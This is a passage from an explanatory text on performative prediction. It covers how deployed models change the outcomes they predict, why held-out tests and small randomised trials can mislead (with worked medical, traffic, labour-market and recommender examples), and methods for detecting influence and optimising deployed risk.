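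We can trust the test in these cases because we know from physics that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. A test set couldn't show this, since the world with no influence has the same past as the other two. The specific outcome a model predicts matters more than the general subject. A rainfall forecast doesn't change the rain, but a forecast of flood deaths may lead people to evacuate and so prevent the deaths.

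Held-out tests are sound for predictions that nobody acts on. They are also sound for a new model that makes the same predictions as the old one, provided that people react only to the predictions. For small updates, they are a fair guide if people's reactions change smoothly with the predictions, because a model that rarely disagrees with the current one will then produce similar data. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a model has much less reason to trust a held-out test.

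### Accurate models that harm patients

Once a model is in use, its developers can collect new data and measure its deployed risk directly. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can stay accurate, or even appear to improve, while the decisions based on it harm patients. Some medical developers and guideline writers have treated continued accuracy on new data as evidence that a model is working well.

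Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the hospital to use it less. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers fit a model to past records, using tumour growth rate to predict the chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer get radiotherapy. But these were the patients it was helping, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The hospital now gives the treatment only to patients who were not benefiting from it.

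To see what happens to accuracy, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
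| Survivors, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Model's average squared loss | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The AUC is the usual measure of discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the AUC rises because the patients whom the model ranked lower now die more often. The squared loss falls because deaths in that group have become more predictable. Although 20 more patients have died, the model performs better by both measures than it did on the historical data.

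van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They study a simple setting with two groups of patients, one treatment and a cutoff that determines who gets it. Before deployment the hospital treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients does not change. Suppose the hospital treated everyone and now treats only the group with the better prognosis. If the treatment helps the patients who lose it, their outcomes get worse and the AUC rises. This is true however high or low the AUC was on historical data, so a good result in validation offers no protection.

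A rise in AUC can also accompany a benefit. The table restates their results for cases in which deployment changes outcomes.

| Who gets treatment after deployment | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
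| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping. Fybish and Susnjak use hospital readmission models as their example of a self-negating prediction. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients normally return to hospital soon after discharge. The hospital starts giving follow-up care to the high-risk group, and only 20 of them return. The AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, even though it has helped prevent 20 readmissions.

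The mathematical setting leaves out common cases, since real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and most models use many features, often continuous ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. They ran simulations to check whether the problem needs extreme conditions. They found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even among treatments that help on average, and found that harmful self-fulfilling models could arise without unusually strong treatment effects.

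### Calibration before and after deployment

Calibration is more informative than AUC in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on historical data must become miscalibrated if its deployment changes the measured outcome of either group. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its forecast for each group equals both the old survival rate and the new one. The rate therefore cannot have changed, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on survival.

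They conclude that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This is too strong if the decision affects more than the measured outcome. Suppose the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours. Their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not prolong their lives.

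A loss of calibration is also hard to interpret. Survival below the forecast might mean that the new policy is harmful, or that the hospital has started admitting sicker patients. If engineers assume drift and retrain the model, it will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. This is correct under the new policy, so the gap between forecast and actual survival disappears, and with it the warning that the policy might be harmful. The hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy from these patients, based on an even worse prognosis.

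From then on, the hospital has no new data on how such patients do with treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Suppose doctors do not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure in this group. Better machines might later make ECMO worthwhile for these patients, but nobody would find out because they would never receive it.

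Records of deaths after a bad prognosis also mix two kinds of case. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes transformative prophecies, which change the outcome, from operative ones, which change only how it comes about. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, the hospital records a correct prediction of death whether the patient would have recovered with further treatment or died of the illness a few days later.

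*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This would remove some misleading deaths from the data. However, doctors may have treated these patients because they looked stronger than their records suggested, which would make them unrepresentative. And the more closely hospitals follow the model, the fewer such patients there will be.

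Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment is a more direct check than measuring accuracy, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They observe that the US and European medicines regulators' monitoring plans focus on predictive performance, which in the radiotherapy example improved as more patients died.

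## Why a small trial can miss the effects of full deployment

A randomised trial gives a new model to some people, withholds it from others and compares the results. This is better than testing the model on held-out data because the trial includes people who have reacted to the model. But a small trial measures how people react when few others have the model, and the firm or agency running the trial usually wants to know what will happen when everyone has it.

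Let Y(a, q) be the mean outcome of people who get the model (a = 1) or do not get it (a = 0) when a share q of the population gets it. A trial estimates Y(1, q) − Y(0, q), usually at a small q. The effect of full deployment is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the outcome when everyone has the model minus the outcome when nobody does. The two are related by

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, q) − Y(0, q)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, q)] + [Y(0, q) − Y(0, 0)].

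The effect of full deployment is the trial's estimate plus the change in users' outcomes as the model spreads from a share q of people to everyone, plus the trial's effect on people who did not get the model. Comparing the two groups in the trial does not measure either of the last two terms. Statisticians often assume that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people get, which would make both terms zero. They call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and call violations of it interference.

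### A faster route that fills up

Suppose every driver in a town takes one of two routes to work. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 15 + 30x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it. At first, few people know about route B and x is 0.2, so route B takes 21 minutes and the average commute is 28.2 minutes.

A navigation service tests an app on 1% of the town's drivers, chosen at random from those who take route A. The app sends them to route B, which now takes 21.3 minutes, so each of them saves 8.7 minutes compared with the drivers still on route A. After this result, the service gives the app to every driver. They all take route B, and the drive takes 45 minutes. For the drivers who used to take route A, the three terms of the equation are −8.7, +23.7 and 0, so their drive takes 15 minutes longer than before.

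The trial overstated the benefit even while it was running. It slowed each of route B's original drivers by 0.3 minutes, and there were twenty of them for every driver in the trial, so their delays offset 6 of the 8.7 minutes saved per trial driver. The comparison left out these delays because the original drivers were in neither group.

A sensible app would avoid sending everyone to a jammed road. Suppose it forecasts the travel time on both routes, drivers switch to the faster one, and the app adjusts its forecasts until they match the actual times.

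| Share of drivers on B | Minutes on B | Minutes saved by taking B instead of A | Average over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 28.20 |
| 0.25 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 28.13 |
| 0.30 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 28.20 |
| 0.40 | 27.0 | 3.0 | 28.80 |
| 0.50 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.00 |
| 1.00 | 45.0 | −15.0 | 45.00 |

Drivers keep switching until half of them are on route B and both routes take 30 minutes. The forecasts are then exactly right. Retraining would not change them, and no other model could have a lower deployed risk. But the average drive is 1.8 minutes longer than before the app existed.

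Trials would have shown a benefit from the app at nearly every stage of its rollout. When 40% of drivers are on route B, a driver who switches to it still saves almost 3 minutes, even though the average drive is already longer than at the start. The average is lowest when a quarter of drivers take route B, but to keep it there, the service would have to leave the other three quarters on a route it knows is 7.5 minutes slower.

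### Competing for the same jobs

Job seekers compete for vacancies much as these drivers compete for road space. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, measured the effects of this competition by varying q. They randomly drew a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% for each of 235 French labour markets, then assigned that share of the market's young, educated job seekers to a job-placement programme.

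According to J-PAL, a research centre that summarises randomised trials of social policies, the share of job seekers with a long-term job eight months later was 2.5 percentage points higher among those offered help than among others in the same areas. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have found long-term employment than job seekers in areas without the programme. Compared with job seekers in areas without the programme, those offered help gained only about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. An ordinary trial in one city would have measured the 2.5-point difference, most of which arose because the programme reduced the comparison group's chances of finding work.

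Only 35% of those offered the counselling enrolled, which J-PAL says partly explains the small net effect. Those who declined got no help but faced the same extra competition. Crepon and colleagues found that the harm to others was greatest in weak labour markets and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers.

The French programme did not depend on a model's recommendations. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, ran a similar experiment with data-driven advice among 92,098 unemployed people in Denmark. For each occupation, they recommended the other occupations that unemployed people had recently moved into most often. Some participants saw these recommendations on the public job-search website, some saw the number of local vacancies in their chosen occupations, and some saw both. Nobody got advice in ten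 municipalities, 60% of job seekers got it in 44 others, and 90% got it in the remaining 44.

People often look for work across municipal borders, so Altmann and colleagues calculated the share of advised job seekers in each municipality and its neighbours together. Where this share was below 50%, recommendations and vacancy information each raised working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where it was above 75%, advised job seekers did about as well as the control group. Applications registered on the site suggest this happened because people with similar profiles got similar advice and ended up applying for the same jobs.

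No municipality had a planned share between 0 and 60%, so the results at low shares come largely from advised people who lived next to one of the ten municipalities without advice. These results therefore have a narrower basis than the full total of 92,098.

The two experiments differ in who was harmed. In France, the help harmed people who didn't receive it, so comparing them with neighbours who did overstated the benefit. In Denmark, Altmann and colleagues found no harm to people without advice, but the advised job seekers crowded out one another. Researchers who advised only a small share of Danish job seekers could have estimated the effect in their trial correctly and still predicted a gain of about 9% that would disappear once advice was widespread.

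### Reactions that need a widely used model

Reacting to a model sometimes takes effort or money, and this may be worthwhile only if the model makes many of the decisions that affect a person. Suppose a borrower can spend $100 to look safer to a new credit model, which saves $500 on any loan that the model prices. If the model prices a random 1% of loans, the expected saving is $5, so nobody spends the $100. Spending it becomes worthwhile when the model prices more than 20% of loans. Borrowers would therefore not adapt in trials at 1%, 5% or 15%, but all of them would after full deployment.

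Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) measured an effect of pricing software that requires wide adoption. They studied German petrol stations, where the software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

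Assad reports that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. A trial that gave the software to one station in each of these markets would therefore have found no effect on margins. Because the stations were competitors setting prices, not people trying to satisfy a decision rule, we can infer little from the size of the effect about how borrowers would adapt. Theories of strategic classification address that question directly.

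### Slow reactions

A trial can also end before people and the system have finished reacting. Fybish and Susnjak note that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed users of a short-video platform for two months and found effects that outlasted the campaign that started them.

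To encourage people to sleep more, the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. The higher use continued for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the campaign. Before the campaign, it had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little data on whether they would watch them. The campaign supplied that data. Many users did watch, and the recommender then showed them more similar videos. Luo and colleagues also found that the mix of recommended videos changed after the campaign, which supports their explanation. However, the platform randomised the campaign and not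 the recommender's learning, so the explanation is less certain than the increase in use.

A trial that ended with the campaign would have missed the weeks of higher use that followed. Early results can also be too favourable. In the French experiment, researchers saw a gain in employment after eight months, but it had disappeared after twelve.

### Trial arms that share training data

Online platforms compare recommendation algorithms through A/B tests, which are randomised trials of two versions of a service. The platform usually keeps retraining both algorithms on shared data during the test. Each algorithm then learns from the behaviour of users who saw the other one's recommendations, which would not happen if the platform used one algorithm for everybody. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting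 error symbiosis bias.

This bias can make the worse algorithm score higher in a trial. Suppose 10% of viewers click on one video clip and 5% click on another, and the platform does not know which is which. A greedy algorithm always shows the clip with the higher click rate so far. If too few of the better clip's first viewers happen to click, the greedy algorithm drops it and never corrects the mistake. If this happens in 30% of launches, the greedy algorithm's average click rate is 8.5%. A second algorithm avoids the mistake by showing a random clip to a tenth of its viewers, and its average click rate is 9.75%.

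In an A/B test with shared data, the greedy algorithm learns from the other algorithm's random clips. It soon finds the better clip and shows it to all of its viewers, so its click rate approaches 10%. The exploring algorithm gets 9.75% because it keeps showing some random clips. The platform therefore chooses the greedy algorithm, and its average click rate drops to 8.5% once neither algorithm is exploring.

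In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove a general version of this result. They measure how many clicks, or other rewards, an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best option. The greedy algorithm's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stays below a constant when it shares data with an algorithm that explores well. The test then favours the wrong algorithm and makes the difference between the two look far smaller than it is. If one algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the better one. Li and colleagues argue that this is often enough for a company, which has to choose an algorithm but can tolerate some error in the size of the improvement.

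Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommendation algorithms. In the worst cases, sharing data made an algorithm's users appear to choose recommended items nearly ten times as often as they would have if everyone had used it. They also looked for the bias in a real trial, in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. Engagement with recent content rose more in control countries whose users had tastes closer to those of users in the treated countries. One would expect this if the recommender learned from users in treated countries and applied the lessons elsewhere. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation across countries does not firmly establish the cause.

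One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. But each then has less data than it would after full deployment, which makes its recommendations worse and may hurt one algorithm more than the other. Running separate systems for every test is also expensive. A stricter version also divides the videos or products between the two groups. In the simulations, this version removed more of the bias than the other designs under the main settings, but it leaves each algorithm with fewer items to recommend.

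Other methods keep some of the shared data. Suppose a new algorithm favours long videos, so the pooled data contain more of them than the old algorithm would have produced. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting each record by how likely it was to arise under the algorithm that is learning from it. With accurate weights, each algorithm trains on the mix of data it would have produced itself. Brennan and colleagues object that these probabilities may be hard to estimate.

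*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler filter for advertising auctions, where a company records an ad's result only if it wins the auction. The new model learns from one of the old model's records only if it would have ranked the same ad highly and would not have bid much less. For example, if the old model bid $1.00 and the new one would have bid $0.80, a filter with a tolerance of 10% discards the record. In a live test, filtering kept measures such as click rate closer to those of a model trained without interference than sharing all records or none did. The best tolerances varied between settings, so each company has to find its own.

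### When the sample and the population react differently

The people in a small trial may also react to a model differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* derives limits on the resulting error. Its example is a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco and then releases it across the Bay Area. If the company knows only how far the data can move, it has to allow for the worst combination of reactions. The San Francisco drivers might trust the forecasts and make them come true, while drivers in the wider area react in ways that make them false. Retraining on the San Francisco data would then reinforce the company's mistake.

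*Performative Learning Theory* illustrates these limits with German employment records. A hypothetical job centre predicts who will remain unemployed and offers training to the people at highest risk. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. If the job centre retrained its model on the changed records, then with 95% confidence, the model's log loss on the original population would exceed its loss on those records by at most 0.3.

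Log loss measures error and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Always forecasting a 50% chance gives a log loss of 0.69, so a margin of 0.3 is wide. Only 0.01 of that margin comes from ordinary sampling error. The other 0.29 depends on the share of people whose records changed, so a larger sample with the same share would not reduce it. The records do not include predictions made at the time, so some or all of the 1,816 changes may have had causes other than the predictions.

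This calculation assumes that only the sample has reacted. To study a national rollout, *Performative Learning Theory* uses a simulation based on another 41,585 people. The simulation assumes that everyone who gets training finds a job. The limit on the error grows as the job centre trains a larger share of people.

For a rollout, the theory also has to estimate the share of the population that will react, based on the share that reacted in the sample. If 3% of 60,147 people react, the estimate for the population is at most about 3.1%. This estimate is reasonable if people react the same way however many others have the model. It fails for the borrowers who adapt only when a model prices more than 20% of loans. None of them would react in a 1% trial, so the theory would estimate that nobody in the population will react.

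### Trials that cover whole regions or periods

If people mostly affect others nearby, a firm can randomise whole regions. Comparing towns where everyone has the navigation app with towns where nobody does would reveal that the app makes the average drive longer. This design assumes that regions have little effect on one another. Brennan and colleagues derive a formula for the bias that remains when two algorithms share data and the data from each are equally useful to both:

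bias ≈ w × (g₀ − g₁).

Here g₀ and g₁ measure how useful the data from the old and new algorithms are, and w is the average strength of a user's links to users in other regions. If nine tenths of users' links, by strength, are within regions, randomising by region removes nine tenths of the bias that randomising individuals would cause. The recommender trial shows that even whole countries may not be separate enough.

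Randomising regions also makes the results less precise. A trial across 98 municipalities has only 98 units to assign, however many people live in them. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) finds that the smallest effect a trial can detect depends on how long it runs and how many units it randomises, so collecting more rows of data is not enough.

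The French and Danish experiments varied the share of people treated from area to area, which shows how the effect changes as a programme grows. But full deployment could have effects that no smaller trial would reveal. For example, employers might create more jobs if applicants improved everywhere, or a recommender might behave differently once all its training data came from users of the new version.

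Another option is a switchback experiment, which switches the model on and off for everyone at different times. Nobody has the model during a control period, so people with the model can't affect people without it at the same moment. The design assumes that the effects of one period don't carry over into the next, and that the analyst can account for other changes over time. These assumptions may be acceptable for traffic that settles within hours, but they are harder to defend if a shopper sees a recommendation under one algorithm and buys the product a week later under the other, or if umbrella sales rise because the rainy season has started. The continued late-night use on the video platform would also distort measurements from the weeks after the campaign.

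In a staged rollout, a firm gives the model to a gradually increasing share of people. This helps only if the firm tracks the average outcome for everyone, because people with the app can keep doing better than people without it while the average gets worse, as on route B. The firm also has to wait long enough at each stage, separate the effect of the rollout from other changes over the same period, and assume that nothing new happens beyond the last stage it has measured. For example, rolling out a credit model to 15% of loans would not show what happens above 20%.

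Li and colleagues propose using staged rollouts to detect when shared data have made the worse algorithm look better. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more users, the platform should distrust the comparison. But in the example of the two video clips, the overall click rate could rise at first, because fewer viewers would see random clips. It would fall only once the exploring group was too small for the greedy algorithm to learn from. A platform that went straight from half of its users to all of them could therefore get no warning before full deployment.

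## Learning how a population responds to predictions

A trial measures the effects of only the models it deploys. A bank choosing among thousands of possible models cannot try them all on its borrowers, so it needs to learn enough about how borrowers respond that it can estimate the effects of an untested model.

### Using past predictions as data

The simplest case is outcome performativity, where predictions change outcomes but not people's recorded features. The outcome is then

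Y = g(X, prediction, noise),

where g is the rule by which a person's features and prediction together produce the outcome. For a website that publishes estimates of what flats are worth, X might be a flat's floor area and Y its sale price. A website that knew g could evaluate any new model offline.

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang propose learning g with ordinary supervised learning. They train a second model that takes the old prediction as an extra input, so it predicts a flat's sale price from its floor area and the website's published estimate.

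This can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose that Y = aX + b × prediction and the website's prediction is always cX. Then Y = (a + bc)X, so we can learn only the sum a + bc from past sales. The table shows three possible markets for a flat of 100 square metres, with prices in thousands of dollars. The old website multiplies the area by 2 and a new one would multiply it by 3.

| Effect of area, a | Effect of estimate, b | Price after old estimate of 200 | Price after new estimate of 300 |
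|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 200 | 225 |
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 300 |

Past sales are the same in all three markets for flats of every size, so supervised learning may pick bad values of a and b. If the middle row is correct but the fitted model matches the bottom row, its forecast for the new website will be off by 75, while a model that ignored the published estimates would be off by only 25. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation based on US census income data. The fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the old prediction and did worse on a new predictor's data than a model without that input.

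### When past records are enough

Random variation in the old predictions solves the problem. Suppose the website randomly raises or lowers each estimate by $10,000. Flats of the same size then have different estimates, and if b is 0.25, those with the higher estimate sell for $5,000 more on average. In the simulations, even a little randomness was enough to recover g from 200,000 examples. Some systems already add random noise to their outputs to protect privacy. But the records cover only predictions that the old system had some chance of making. The website can't learn the effect of raising an estimate by $100,000 from variation of $10,000, unless it assumes that the effect grows at a constant rate. It also has to log each published estimate, because the model's original output no longer determines what was published.

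Discrete predictions can also help show how people respond. If a bank approves every applicant who scores above 600, applicants at 599 and 601 are nearly identical but get different decisions. A jump in their later outcomes at 600 therefore measures the effect of the decision, as long as nothing else changes abruptly there. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Applying the result to someone who scored 450 also requires assuming that the decision has the same effect whatever the applicant's features. The bank has to record each decision and features precise enough to show who was close to the cutoff.

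The website can also learn b if its old model was more complex than the natural relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose that sale prices would rise in a straight line with floor area if nobody published estimates, but the website's estimates follow a curve. If sale prices now curve as well, the estimates must be the cause, and the website can calculate b from the size of the curve in prices. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect large modern models to meet this condition often. However, the website cannot confirm from past sales that the natural relationship is a straight line, since prices might have curved even without the estimates. The website also needs either a log of its estimates or the exact old model and inputs to recompute them.

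Few standard data sets include the predictions in use when the data were collected, so researchers can seldom apply these methods to them. A study of dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools is an exception.

A firm does not always need to recover all of g. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof by Kim and Perdomo that applies to data collected under randomised predictions. If the sets of losses and candidate models are simple enough, some simple summary of people's responses identifies the best candidate for every loss in the set, however complicated g is.

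All these methods assume no interference. If a higher estimate for one flat raised its price only by making it look better than the flat next door, randomising individual estimates would mislead for the same reason as the small trial of the navigation app. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise using the fitted model only for small updates, because in their simulations its errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones.

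### Testing for influence

Before trying to learn g, a bank might want to know whether its predictions have any effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that a bank can run before it has trained a model. It labels each applicant "likely to default" or "unlikely to default" at random, treats them accordingly, and compares the default rates of the two groups. Let s be the sum of the two rates and d their difference. For the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

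N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²).

If 15% of one group and 10% of the other default, N is about 336. If the rates are 11% and 10%, N is about 7,200. At these sizes, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test will miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many people.

At any sample size, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these ranges regions of indistinguishability. With 10,000 people per group and default rates near 50%, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 1.4 percentage points. The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike. If a bad forecast made half of a school's students work harder and the other half give up, the average might not change.

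Predictions can also change which cases arrive. If a bank approves many small business loans, more small businesses may apply. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents CheckerBoard, a test that distinguishes drift caused by a model from ordinary drift.

The test replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. For example, it might predict repayment for all small loans and default for all large ones, then swap the two predictions after every 1,000 applications. Within each period, it compares the first 100 applications with the last 100 to see which kinds have become more common. If approvals attract similar applications, small loans will become more common while the test predicts repayment for them and less common after the swap. Changes with another cause, such as a recession, would not normally follow this timetable.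 A statistical test then checks whether the changes in the mix of applications match the pattern of predictions.

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the test on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. The test detected influence more often when the influence was stronger or the periods were longer. In one set of runs with self-negating predictions, it detected the weakest influence in 4% of runs, an influence ten times stronger in half, and one a hundred times stronger in all. It also reported influence in 10% of runs that had none. Across the experiments, false alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs, which is high for a test with a significance threshold of 1%.

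The researchers also added artificial influence to real data sets. CheckerBoard detected all but the weakest influence in records of loans and water quality. It failed completely on credit card records in which 0.172% of transactions belonged to the rarer class. The researchers had no real data set with known influence to test it on.

Drift unrelated to the predictions can hide their effect or look like one. The test still worked when the data shifted suddenly, unless the shifts came more often than the predictions swapped. Gradual drift did little harm in the main simulations, but Gower-Winter and colleagues describe how it could distort the result. If applicants are already moving from large loans to small ones during a period when the test favours small loans, the test will falsely detect an effect of its predictions. Drift in the opposite direction can cancel out a real effect. Longer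 periods make weak influence easier to detect but leave more time for such coincidences.

Standard drift detectors do not solve this problem. One that monitors the data detected the change but could not identify its cause. Another, which monitors a model's errors, detected nothing, because self-fulfilling predictions need not increase errors. CheckerBoard became less sensitive when it shared the stream with a working model, because that model soon brought the data to a stable state. The mix of cases then stopped changing, even though the predictions were still influencing it. A bank that sees no drift therefore cannot conclude that its model has no influence.

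### Searching by small changes

To find an optimal model, a bank can change its current model slightly, deploy the result and see whether the deployed risk falls. It then adjusts the model in the direction that lowered the risk, and repeats. This is called derivative-free optimisation because the bank estimates the slope of the deployed risk from trials instead of calculating it.

In the earlier biased-coin example, retraining stops at the stable model, θ = 0.25, which has a deployed risk of 0.1875. Deploying θ = 0.26 gives a lower risk, 0.1866, so the search continues towards the optimal model at θ = 1/3.

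The difference between these two risks is only 0.0009, and single tosses vary far more than that. To reduce the standard error to half the difference, the engineer would need over 400,000 tosses under each model. A larger change would be easier to measure but give a less accurate slope.

*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) reduces how much a firm has to learn from trials. A firm knows its own loss function, so it can calculate, without deploying anything, how a change to its model would affect the fit to current data. It needs new deployments only to measure steering. At the coin's stable model, a tiny change has no effect on the fit to current tosses, so the slope of −0.1 comes entirely from steering.

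In each round, Du and colleagues' method collects data under the current model, under one slightly altered version for each parameter, and under a proposed new model. If the proposal lowers the deployed risk by about as much as the method predicted, the firm adopts it and may take a larger step next time. Otherwise, the firm keeps the current model and takes a smaller step. A model with 20 parameters needs 22 deployments per round. This may be practical for a traffic service but not for a lender, whose borrowers react slowly.

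### When small changes lead to the wrong place

A search by small steps can stop at a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall. This cannot happen if the deployed risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. But the deployed risk may not be convex even when the loss is.

Take the self-fulfilling forecast from earlier, where publishing p makes the chance of an event 0.75p + 0.05. With squared loss, the deployed risk is

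0.05 + 0.65p − 0.5p².

The risk is highest at p = 0.65 and falls on either side. A forecaster who starts at 0.7 and makes small improvements will end at p = 1, with a risk of 0.20. Always forecasting 0 would have a risk of 0.05, but reaching that forecast from 0.7 through small changes would mean first increasing the risk. If the chance of the event were fixed, expected squared loss would be convex in the forecast, with a single minimum. Here it has a peak instead because more extreme forecasts also make the event more predictable.

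Miller and colleagues worked out when this cannot happen. With a single parameter and smooth functions, the curvature of the deployed risk is the sum of three parts:

- the curvature of the loss on fixed data, which is at least γ
- twice the interaction between changing the model and moving the data, which can be as low as −2εβ
- the curvature that comes from moving the data while the model being tested stays fixed.

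Here ε is the sensitivity, and β is the loss's smoothness, which limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. Miller and colleagues assume that the last part is never negative, a condition they call mixture dominance. Suppose a bank deploys a model halfway between two others. Under mixture dominance, the loss of any fixed model on the resulting data is no higher than the average of its losses on the data produced by deploying each of the other two. The same holds for other weighted averages. A cutoff that affects many people at once can violate this condition.

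Adding the parts gives a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, so the deployed risk is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), or equivalently if the influence ratio ρ = εβ/γ is at most 1/2. For the coin, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the minimum curvature is 1.2, which is also the exact curvature. For the self-fulfilling forecast, ε is 0.75 and the formula gives −1, which matches the hill.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner print the constant as β − 2εγ, but β and γ should be swapped, giving γ − 2εβ. An example from Miller and colleagues, in which the stable model has the highest deployed risk, confirms this. The deployed risk in that example is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², so its curvature is γ − 2εβ. If γ = 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.4, the curvature is −0.6 and the curve bends downwards. The printed formula gives 1.2, which would wrongly imply that the curve bends upwards.

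Lee and Zrnic use the constants in the original order and show that convexity is easier to achieve when only part of the data responds to the model. If half of the data responds, the minimum curvature is γ − εβ, so the deployed risk stays convex up to twice the sensitivity allowed when all of the data responds.

The loss can remain convex even when predictions strongly influence outcomes. Miller and colleagues give the example of forecasting an election margin when forecasts change turnout. If the margin shifts by a constant amount for each unit change in a model parameter, the forecast's error is a linear function of the parameters, so its square is convex however large the shifts are.

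### Ruling out models without deploying them

If the deployed risk might not be convex, a firm has to look across the whole range of models. This resembles a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler decides which machines to play and learns only the payout of the machine just played. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a bank learns much more. After deploying model θ, it can calculate the loss of every other model on the resulting data. The bound that earlier limited the gap between held-out loss and deployed risk then applies to any other model θ':

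PR(θ') ≤ Risk(θ', D(θ)) + Lε‖θ' − θ‖,

where ‖θ' − θ‖ is the distance between the models. Subtracting the last term gives the lower limit. The bank discards θ' if its lower limit is above another model's upper limit, and each new deployment narrows the limits for nearby models.

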